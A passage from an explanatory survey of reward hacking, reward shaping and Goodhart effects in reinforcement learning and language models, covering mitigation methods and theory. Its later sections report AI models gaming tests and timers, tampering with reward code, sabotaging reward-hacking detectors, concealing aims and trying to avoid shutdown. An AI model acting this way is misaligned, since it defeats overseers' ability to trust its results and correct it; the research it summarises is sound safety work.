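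This experiment is weak evidence about real reward models because it used one prompt and one planted error. That error, a large bonus for a single token, is exactly the kind the method targets. The agents trained with the new method also stayed closer to the original model and began to exploit the bonus towards the end of training, so the method may only have delayed the problem. The clean reward doesn't penalise repetition, so it can't measure how much harm the bonus token did.

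The post also examined sharpness directly by changing the parameters of ten ordinarily trained agents along the direction in which the objective curves most. For small changes, the curvature was similar whether or not the agents were exploiting the reward. Larger changes showed that the exploiting agents were on much taller peaks in the objective than the others. The difference was clearest when the author changed only the last layer of the network.

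The exploitable reward in the second experiment gave 1 point for every occurrence of the word, with no upper limit. An output with ten occurrences scores about 10, while positive writing scores at most 0.5. Multiplying a reward by 20 makes every peak 20 times as sharp without changing its shape, so the steep peak for the exploit may mostly reflect its larger reward. A fair comparison would divide each curve by the height of its peak.

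### Making high scores worth less

Designers can also flatten the reward itself. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off below a fixed limit. They compare the policy's answer with a reference answer from the starting model and use

p(r − r_ref)

as the reward, where r and r_ref are the two raw scores and p is the same function as before. The result is the probability, according to the reward model, that people would prefer the policy's answer. At the start of training the two scores are similar, which is where the curve is steepest. Raising the score difference from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004. If very high scores are mostly errors, the policy has little to gain from pursuing them.

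This transformation preserves the ranking of two answers to the same prompt when both are compared with the same reference answer, but it can change which policy has the highest average reward. Suppose one policy always beats the reference by 2 points, and another beats it by 10 half the time and ties otherwise. The second policy has the higher average raw score, 5 against 2, but after the transformation it averages 0.75 and the first averages 0.88. The new reward favours consistent, moderate improvement over occasional very high scores, which is desirable only if those scores are suspect.

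Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a second network, the critic, to estimate returns. After one pass through the data, DeepSeek-V3 compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's. The policy's length-adjusted win rate was 0.1% with the raw reward and 70.8% with the transformed reward. The KL penalty was very weak in these runs, which made failure with the raw reward more likely. In a separate test, a stronger KL penalty also reduced the proxy reward and raised the win rate.

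Limiting the reward accounts for much of the benefit by itself. Rescaling rewards to lie between 0 and 1, using the lowest and highest scores seen so far, gave a win rate of 67.0%. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of their running average gave 0%, probably because that limit rises with the policy's scores. The shape of the reward curve also matters, since a curve that started gently and then rose abruptly slowed early learning and later led to exploitation.

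Fu and colleagues think that the method mainly helps the critic, which has trouble learning to predict very large rewards. In their tests with GRPO, which has no critic, the benefit was smaller. GRPO's normalisation may also play a part, because it enlarges the differences that the curve has just reduced. The experiments don't show that the method works by avoiding sharp peaks. Their supporting theorem explains little about these results, because it only limits the variance of returns to 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their discount factor of 0.999.

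The transformation did little to improve the best policy reached during training. Its main benefit was that a good policy stayed good for longer, so the designer didn't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. Qwen3-4B-Base, which didn't collapse with the raw reward, gained less than the models that collapsed.

### Restricting the direction of updates

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a gradient penalty controls the size of an update but not its direction. They compared the main direction of parameter change at steps 20 and 80 of training. In a run without exploitation, the similarity between the two directions averaged about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run with exploitation, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1.

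The method begins with a few steps of supervised training on clean data. For each weight matrix, it finds the one, five or ten directions that account for most of the resulting change. During reinforcement learning, it keeps only the part of the gradient that lies in these directions.

They tested the method on mathematics problems with a loophole that let the model earn reward without solving them. The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the true reward came from an evaluation without the loophole:

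| Method | Highest true reward | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

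Sharpness-aware minimisation, a related way to find flat optima, calculates each update at the worst nearby setting of the parameters instead of the current one. Like the gradient penalty, it only delayed the collapse. Ackermann and colleagues first called their paper *Gradient Regularization Prevents Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and later changed "Prevents" to "Mitigates", which fits these results better.

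The trusted directions look much more effective, but the comparison favours them. Their method learns from clean examples, which provide some information about the intended behaviour, and the other methods don't have this information. The versions with five and ten directions also resisted exploitation only until about step 200. Judging by the batch size, two passes through the data end at around step 190, so the table stops just before those versions may start to fail. Deng and colleagues call the work preliminary. A fixed set of directions could also prevent a model from learning useful skills that the clean examples didn't cover.

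### When the correct reward is sharp

In mathematics, "the answer is 12" and "the answer is 13" differ by one character, but one may be right and the other wrong. If we measure distance in characters, the true reward is as sharp as possible. L is then so large that Lδ exceeds K, and the theorem no longer applies.

Ackermann and colleagues reply that the distance between answers should reflect their meaning. By that standard, 12 and 13 are far apart, while a wrong answer with extra brackets is close to the same wrong answer without them. They suggest measuring distance in the model's internal representations, but concede that it could be reasonable to insist on rewarding only one answer in one format.

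The reply is sensible but makes the premise hard to test. Unless researchers choose the distance measure in advance, they can call any correct jump a large difference in meaning and any incorrect jump a small one. Flatness in the parameters must also correspond to flatness under that measure, and nobody has shown this for a language model.

A sharp optimum can also arise when the reward is correct. *Flat-RLVR* (Kim, Lee and Yoon, 2026) studies models trained with reliable checks of the final answer. Such training often makes a model repeat a few common solutions and stop producing rarer correct ones. The paper shows that, under certain assumptions, seeking flat optima slows this loss of variety. In its experiments, doing so raised the chance that at least one of 256 attempts was correct, while accuracy on single attempts stayed about the same. A sharp peak may therefore mean that a policy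 has become too narrow, even though its answers are right.

### Flat exploits

Some exploits are broad plateaus in the reward rather than sharp peaks. If a judge gives high scores to any long and confident answer, thousands of differently worded answers will earn them, and small changes to the policy will barely lower the reward. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty could even encourage exploitation here, though they didn't observe this and knew of no proxy with this property. A loophole that works regardless of wording would be a plausible example, and it might explain why the penalty failed to protect the policy for long in Deng and colleagues' test.

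Expected reward can look flat around even a narrow exploit once the policy produces it almost every time. Suppose a softmax policy has one logit per answer, and the reward is 1 for the exploit and 0 for every other answer. If the policy produces the exploit 70% of the time, lowering the exploit's logit by 1 reduces its probability to 46%, so the expected reward falls by 0.24. If the policy produces the exploit 99.9% of the time, the same change reduces the expected reward by less than 0.002. A low gradient norm may therefore mean that the policy has avoided the exploit or that it now produces almost nothing else. A sudden rise in the norm, as in the experiment with the judge, is probably a more useful warning than a high or low value.

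### The same policy with different sharpness

Sharpness also depends on how a network represents its policy. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) proved that many networks can be made arbitrarily sharper without changing what they compute. In a network with rectified linear units, for example, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves every output unchanged.

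Suppose a policy's output depends only on the product of two parameters, a and b, and that the expected reward is

1 − (ab − 1)²

With a = b = 1, increasing b by 0.01 raises the product ab to 1.01 and lowers the reward by 0.0001. With a = 100 and b = 0.01, the policy behaves identically, but increasing b by 0.01 doubles the product and reduces the reward to zero.

Dinh and colleagues also considered defining flatness by the volume of the region where the loss is nearly constant. For the networks in their theorem, that volume is infinite at every minimum, so all minima count as equally flat. The survey *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018) accepts that flat minima and good performance on new data often go together, but concludes that changing the definition of flatness can reverse the conclusion.

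Sharpness can still be useful despite this objection. Ackermann and colleagues mostly compare stages of a single training run, or runs that begin from the same model, and ordinary training is unlikely to multiply one layer by 100 and divide the next by the same number. Kim, Lee and Yoon also mention a version of sharpness-aware minimisation that scales its perturbations to the size of the parameters. But the choice of which parameters to perturb matters in practice. Ackermann and colleagues usually leave out the first and last layers, and in a small test on the summarisation task, including them reduced the win rate from 58.4% to 49.1% at the same penalty strength.

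### Does sharpness cause the exploitation?

Some of these difficulties don't arise with images, because the distance between two images is easy to define. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, measured reward sharpness by how far an image's score could fall after a slight change to its pixels. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one reward model and used two others to estimate what people would prefer. The sharper the reward was around the generated images, the lower those images scored on the other two models, with correlations of −0.80 and −0.67.

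However, both quantities can change steadily during a training run, which would make them strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. The two evaluators may also share errors with the reward model used for training. The problem of shared trends also affects Ackermann and colleagues' observation that gradient norm, sharpness and preference loss fall together after each reset.

Interventions are more informative. Kim and Sim removed narrow peaks by replacing each image's score with the lowest score among nearby images, and found that image quality improved. Ackermann and colleagues reduced exploitation by penalising the gradient. But each method also changes how quickly and how far the policy moves, and a policy that learns more slowly has less chance to find exploits.

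Ackermann and colleagues found that with a strong gradient penalty on the summarisation task, the proxy's preference loss fell below its value at the start of training. This is hard to explain by the policy staying near the starting model, which would have kept the loss roughly unchanged. The penalty seems to have moved the policy to outputs that the proxy could judge more accurately, although this doesn't show that sharpness was the reason. A cleaner test would compare policies that differ in sharpness but earn the same proxy reward and have moved equally far from the starting model.

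## Misspecification, specification gaming and what the policy has learned

Researchers use at least six overlapping terms for failures like the circling boat and the padded solutions. Each term puts the fault in a different place and so suggests a different remedy. The corridor, with its goal at the right-hand end, provides a test case for each:

| Term | What goes wrong | Test case |
|---|---|---|
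| Reward misspecification | The proxy reward prefers behaviour the designer doesn't want | The door pays 0.5, more than the 0.39 for walking to the goal |
| Reward hacking | The agent earns proxy reward by behaviour that is poor by the true reward | The agent leaves by that door |
| Specification gaming | The agent satisfies the literal wording of a task, which need not be a reward function | An operator asks a trained robot to leave the corridor quickly, and it uses the door |
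| Goodhart's law | Optimising a measure first improves what the designer cares about and later harms it | With a bonus for each step to the right, the agent learns to reach the goal, and later to step back and forth in front of it |
| Reward tampering | The agent interferes with the process that produces the reward | The agent overwrites the number in which the computer stores its reward |
| Goal misgeneralisation | The reward was right in training, but the policy competently pursues something else in a new situation | The designer moves the goal to the left-hand end, and the agent still walks right |

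Misspecification is a property of the reward function and exists before any training, whereas reward hacking is something a policy does. An agent that has not yet found the door has a misspecified reward but isn't hacking it. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. The wish was misspecified, but the hacking occurred only when the genie carried it out literally and the king's food and daughter turned to gold.

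*Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines misspecification in terms of the agent as well as the reward. A reward is misspecified if the policy the agent finds for it doesn't meet the user's expectations. This can happen because the user has mistaken beliefs about the agent. By this definition, a reward that carelessly gives points for leaving the corridor could be fine for a robot that can't open doors but misspecified for one that can.

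The distinction between hacking and tampering is also unclear. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) treats tampering as a special case of hacking, since a reward function could in principle penalise any interference that shows up in the state.

### Poor shaping among other causes

Krakovna and colleagues list badly designed shaping as one source of misspecified rewards and give the boat race as their example. The other sources they list don't require a shaping term. A designer can describe the desired result incompletely, as with the flipped Lego brick. A reward learned from people's judgments can reproduce their mistakes. In one experiment, a simulated hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person evaluating it. A learned reward can also generalise poorly to behaviour that nobody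 has judged.

Designers can be wrong about the environment too. A bug in a simulator let a robot that was supposed to learn to walk hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead. Krakovna and colleagues take such cases seriously because the underlying error is an assumption that the designer never noticed making. The designer of a real traffic-control system might similarly assume that the routing software has no security holes.

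Potential-based shaping therefore deals with only one of these causes, since a blocked camera or a simulator bug affects the task reward itself.

### What it takes for a proxy to be unhackable

Skalse and colleagues asked when a designer can optimise a proxy without any risk of hacking. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

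A proxy reward and the true reward are hackable if moving from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable. Ties don't count as disagreements, so an unhackable proxy may still give equal returns to policies whose true returns differ.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. Suppose the proxy reward is 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen. If the robot always either cleans a room or leaves it alone, this proxy is unhackable, because cleaning the kitchen can never make up for more than one missed room. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks them the other way round.

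Even the first proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and never cleans anything else earns an average of 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks it lower even though its true reward is higher.

The general reason is that return is linear in visit counts. Let F(s, a) be how often a policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Its return is

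J(π) = Σ F(s, a) · R(s, a)

Suppose a policy can adjust two of these counts independently by small amounts. The true reward is 1 for each visit of either kind, and the proxy gives 1 for the first kind and 0.9 for the second. If the policy raises the first count by 0.0095 and lowers the second by 0.01, the proxy return rises by 0.0005 and the true return falls by 0.0005. An exchange like this exists however close the two rewards are, unless they rank all policies identically.

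Skalse and colleagues prove this for any set of policies that contains every small variation of at least one of its members. Within such a set, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only those that act almost deterministically, doesn't help, because both sets still meet this condition. If the set is finite, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the true reward without giving them all the same return, as with the robot that doesn't act at random.

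Potential-based shaping meets even the strict condition. Its extra rewards cancel, so policies rank in the same order under the shaped reward and the task reward, and no policy can hack one reward relative to the other.

Ordinary bonuses are usually hackable even when they do not change the best policy. With γ = 0.9, a bonus of 0.05 for each step to the right was too small to make looping better than finishing. But suppose an agent one step from the goal walks 20 cells to the left before returning to finish. Its shaped return is about 0.07, while an agent that loops forever earns about 0.24. The agent that never finishes scores higher under the proxy, so the pair of rewards is hackable. A competent learner would adopt neither behaviour, since finishing at once earns 1.05.

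Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict, partly because it treats both kinds of disagreement between the proxy and the true reward alike. It hardly matters if some elaborate behaviour has a low proxy reward but a very high true reward, since training is unlikely to find it. In their example, a robot learning to wash dishes won't solve climate change by accident. They also stress that a hackable proxy doesn't guarantee hacking. They advise using a learned reward to produce a policy, which people should validate before using it.

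### Why training first helps and then harms

Since almost every proxy is hackable, designers need to know how far they can optimise one before it does damage. Goodhart's law predicts that a proxy will be a good guide only up to some level of optimisation. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains this geometrically.

They treat each policy's visit counts as the coordinates of a point. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. Because return is linear, each reward function corresponds to a direction in which return rises fastest. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, a policy inside the solid that moves in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. Eventually the policy reaches a face and can't continue in the same direction,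 so it moves along the face in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose a robot has only one state and at each step can idle, sweep the hall or wash the kitchen. The true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but the designer sets the proxy rewards to 0, 3 and 2. The possible policies form a triangle with one activity at each corner. A robot that starts by always idling and follows the steepest path on the proxy makes the following progress:

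| Stage | Idle | Hall | Kitchen | Proxy reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Edge of the triangle | 0% | 80% | 20% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 3 | 1 |

At first, both rewards rise because any work is better than idling. Once the robot has no idle time left, it can gain proxy reward only by moving time from the kitchen to the hall, which lowers the true reward. The proxy's values for the hall and the kitchen were wrong from the start, but the error was harmless while the robot still had idle time.

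In this picture, adding a potential-based term doesn't change the reward's direction, provided we ignore components that can't affect how policies are ranked. Other bonuses usually change the direction, and the change is greater when the bonus is larger relative to the task reward.

Karwowski and colleagues estimated how often the true return drops by generating many small environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. For each, they drew a true reward and an unrelated reward at random, then blended the two to make a series of proxies. The true return rose and later fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. Because the rewards were randomly generated, this figure doesn't estimate how often rewards written by people go wrong.

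They also derived a stopping rule. The designer has to supply an angle θ that is at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the unknown true reward. Training stops when

(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R_proxy‖

Distance here means distance between visit counts, and ‖R_proxy‖ is the size of the proxy reward after removing the components that don't affect the ranking. In the cleaning example, the angle is about 49 degrees, so training stops when the gain per unit of distance falls below 1.63. The gain is 2.16 on the way to the edge and 0.71 along it, so the rule stops training at the edge, where the true reward is highest on this path. If the designer had wrongly assumed an angle of 10 degrees, training would have continued to the end.

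In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It loses reward because it stops as soon as any true reward within the angle θ could start to fall. If the true rewards in the example had been 2 for the hall and 1 for the kitchen, stopping at the edge would have given 1.8, while continuing would have given 2. Losses were smaller when θ was small.

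The rule is hard to apply to a large model. Estimating visit counts takes a lot of computation, and nobody knows the angle in advance unless they can evaluate the true reward in some other way, such as by asking experts. Neural network training also only roughly follows the steepest path through visit counts.

### More capable agents and sudden drops

Krakovna and colleagues warned that a very good algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error, one that a poorer algorithm would miss. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early test of this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting social-distancing rules in an epidemic, playing the Atari game Riverraid and giving insulin to a diabetic patient. They then trained policies of different sizes, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many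 parameters as the smallest.

They distinguished three kinds of error. A proxy can weight the right considerations wrongly, measure a different quantity from the intended one, or measure the right quantity in too small an area.

| Task | Error in the proxy | Kind | Did larger policies earn less true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | Weight | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Weight | Yes, suddenly |
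| Traffic | Average speed instead of commuting time | Quantity | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Area | Yes, suddenly |
| Epidemic | Health cost too small | Weight | No |
| Epidemic | Political cost left out | Quantity | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weight | No |
| Riverraid | Survival without shooting instead of points | Quantity | No |
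| Insulin | Health risk instead of cost to the patient | Quantity | Yes, gradually |

The traffic task is an example of a sudden drop. The policy controls some of the cars on a motorway, and the rest behave like human drivers. With average speed as the proxy, small policies learned to join the motorway while slowing the other cars only a little. Larger policies stopped their own cars on the slip road and never joined. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but the people in the stopped cars never got to work. The designer would have seen no gradual decline beforehand, because the larger policies switched to a completely different behaviour.

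Larger policies earned lower true reward with only one of the four proxies that had a wrong weight, compared with four of the five with other errors. This may mildly reassure designers of shaped rewards, who spend much of their time adjusting weights. But nine proxies are too few for a firm conclusion, and a proxy that looks safe in one comparison may fail in another. When Pan and colleagues trained a Riverraid agent for longer with too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

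A policy could hack the proxy reward even when that reward correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 episodes from each policy and found it clearly positive in most cases, including some in which the true reward fell. The correlation was lower for trained policies than for policies early in training, so an early check would have overstated how closely the two rewards matched later. They also tried to detect bad policies by how much their actions differed from those of a trusted policy. Every detector scored under 60% on at least one task, compared with 50% for guessing.

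In the insulin task, whether the result counts as a failure depends on a judgment about the true reward. Larger policies reduced the patient's medical risk but used more insulin, at a higher total cost. Pan and colleagues call this a failure because they take the view of a patient who can't afford the treatment, but a richer patient might call it a success.

### Exploits by current language models

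Language models combine several of these errors, because their rewards often come from imperfect judges or from programs that check only part of the task. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture

r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is the probability that an answer is really acceptable, s is some irrelevant feature that people's recorded preferences happen to favour, and α measures how well the reward fits its purpose. Suppose an accurate answer has q = 0.8 and s = 0.2, and a flattering one has q = 0.5 and s = 0.9. With α = 0.8, the accurate answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.58. With α = 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 0.7 to 0.5, and training on this reward makes answers less acceptable. The paper constructs a similar case in which the reward looks predictive during training and still lowers the true acceptance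 rate.

In programming, the usual exploit is to pass the tests without writing a working program, for example by storing the expected outputs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 exploited the scoring in about 30% of its attempts at one set of AI research tasks, but in under 1% on a broader set of tasks. The difference may be partly because the model was shown how the first set was scored. In one case, the model had to make a program faster and altered the timer instead.

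Altering a timer is close to the border between gaming and tampering, because the timer is an input to the score and not the score itself. Such exploits show that a model has found a way to score well, but not whether it has learned the goal of scoring well, the goal of appearing successful, or a habit of taking shortcuts.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that an agent trained to maximise reward won't necessarily want reward. In policy-gradient training, the reward determines how strongly each update reinforces the actions that came before the reward. The policy need not represent the reward, let alone value it.

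Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever produced the action, probably something to do with recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it still has no particular reason to press it, because its training never reinforced thoughts about the button. It might even avoid the button, since pressing it repeatedly would train the robot to press buttons instead of picking up rubbish.

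Training does select policies with high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal, reaching red objects and obtaining reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but most people care more about other things.

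Turner also argues against treating a reward function as a statement of what the designer wants, and mentions shaping as the clearest counterexample. A designer who rewards each step along the corridor doesn't value the steps themselves.

Critics reply that the selection argument depends on reward and task completion going together throughout training. A misspecified shaping term makes them diverge. If the corridor bonus is too large, a policy that heads for the goal earns less than one that loops, so training will tend to eliminate the goal-reaching policy. A simple agent will probably just learn a habit of looping. A system that understands its situation could instead learn to work out what earns reward in each new task, a strategy that would earn high reward wherever reward and task completion differ.

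This is more plausible for language models than for the robot. Their training data includes text about reinforcement learning before their own reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward may already be present for training to reinforce, as Turner has since acknowledged. In 2023, Turner also added a note restricting the argument to methods that learn a policy directly from rewards. It does not cover an agent that plans by predicting the reward of each possible action, because that agent is built to target reward.

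Tampering with the reward is the clearest sign that an agent values reward itself. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested for it by training a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then giving it access to the code that calculated its reward. The model altered the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials, which fits Turner's view that such agents don't mainly pursue reward. But a comparison model without the training on gaming never altered the code, so that training seems to have made tampering more likely.

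Behaviour during training can't settle what a policy has learned. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses the actions a motive would produce to predict how strongly training favours it, so motives that lead to the same actions are equally favoured. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes three kinds of system that could all score about as well as possible in training. The first seeks reward or something closely tied to it. The second has some further aim and behaves well in training to gain influence later. The third has a patchwork of narrower motives that happen to produce high-scoring behaviour together. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that such systems could act very differently once deployed.

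### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Researchers can separate some of these possibilities by changing the situation after training. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues did this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training. When the researchers placed it elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

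The reward for collecting the coin was correct, and no shaping term was involved. The Optimization Verification test would not have detected a problem in training, because running to the end and collecting the coin were the same behaviour there. Langosco and colleagues made the failure much rarer by moving the coin in a small percentage of the training levels. This change to the environment reduced the ambiguity, which a larger reward for the coin would have left in place.

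Another of their tasks is closer to reward shaping. The agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When Langosco and colleagues made keys plentiful, the agent kept collecting them even when it had more than it could use. It had learned to treat keys as an end rather than a means to the reward, although it had never been rewarded for picking them up. A bonus for each key might well have strengthened this habit, but the experiment didn't include one.

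### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

A policy that exploits its reward may learn something more general than the exploit. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of this in language models. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One way to cheat was to end the test program early with a signal that meant success.

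Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming tests. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about concealing its aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of attempts. Safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools.

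The most informative result came from changing the training prompts to say that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The model cheated just as readily, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reward and the exploit were the same, so the difference must have come from what the cheating meant in context. This supports Turner's claim that the reward function alone doesn't determine what a policy learns.

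Taylor and colleagues found a related effect in August 2025 with milder training material. They trained several language models on about a thousand examples of harmless exploits in small tasks, such as writing poems and simple functions. One of the models, GPT-4.1, later wrote about setting up a dictatorship and tried to avoid being shut down. The training was supervised, so the study shows how a model can generalize from examples of gaming. It didn't use reinforcement learning to test which exploits a model would discover when trained on a reward.

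These results concern tasks in which a model could get credit by cheating, or examples of such cheating. They don't show that shaping terms have the same effect. A model can easily recognise that faking a test result contradicts the purpose of the task. Writing extra steps because each one earns a bonus is behaviour the reward explicitly encourages, so it may be closer to the training in which the prompt permitted cheating. However, the exploits in Taylor and colleagues' examples were often no worse than this kind of padding. The experiments on summed step scores and length rewards measured only accuracy on mathematics problems, so they can't show whether padding leads to other kinds of misconduct.

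The invariance theorem also does not determine what a policy will do outside training. With or without a potential in the corridor, a neural network could learn to head for the goal or simply to walk right. If the goal never moves, both behaviors earn the same return, and a steeper potential does not favor heading for the goal. Moving the goal during training favors the policy that heads for it.
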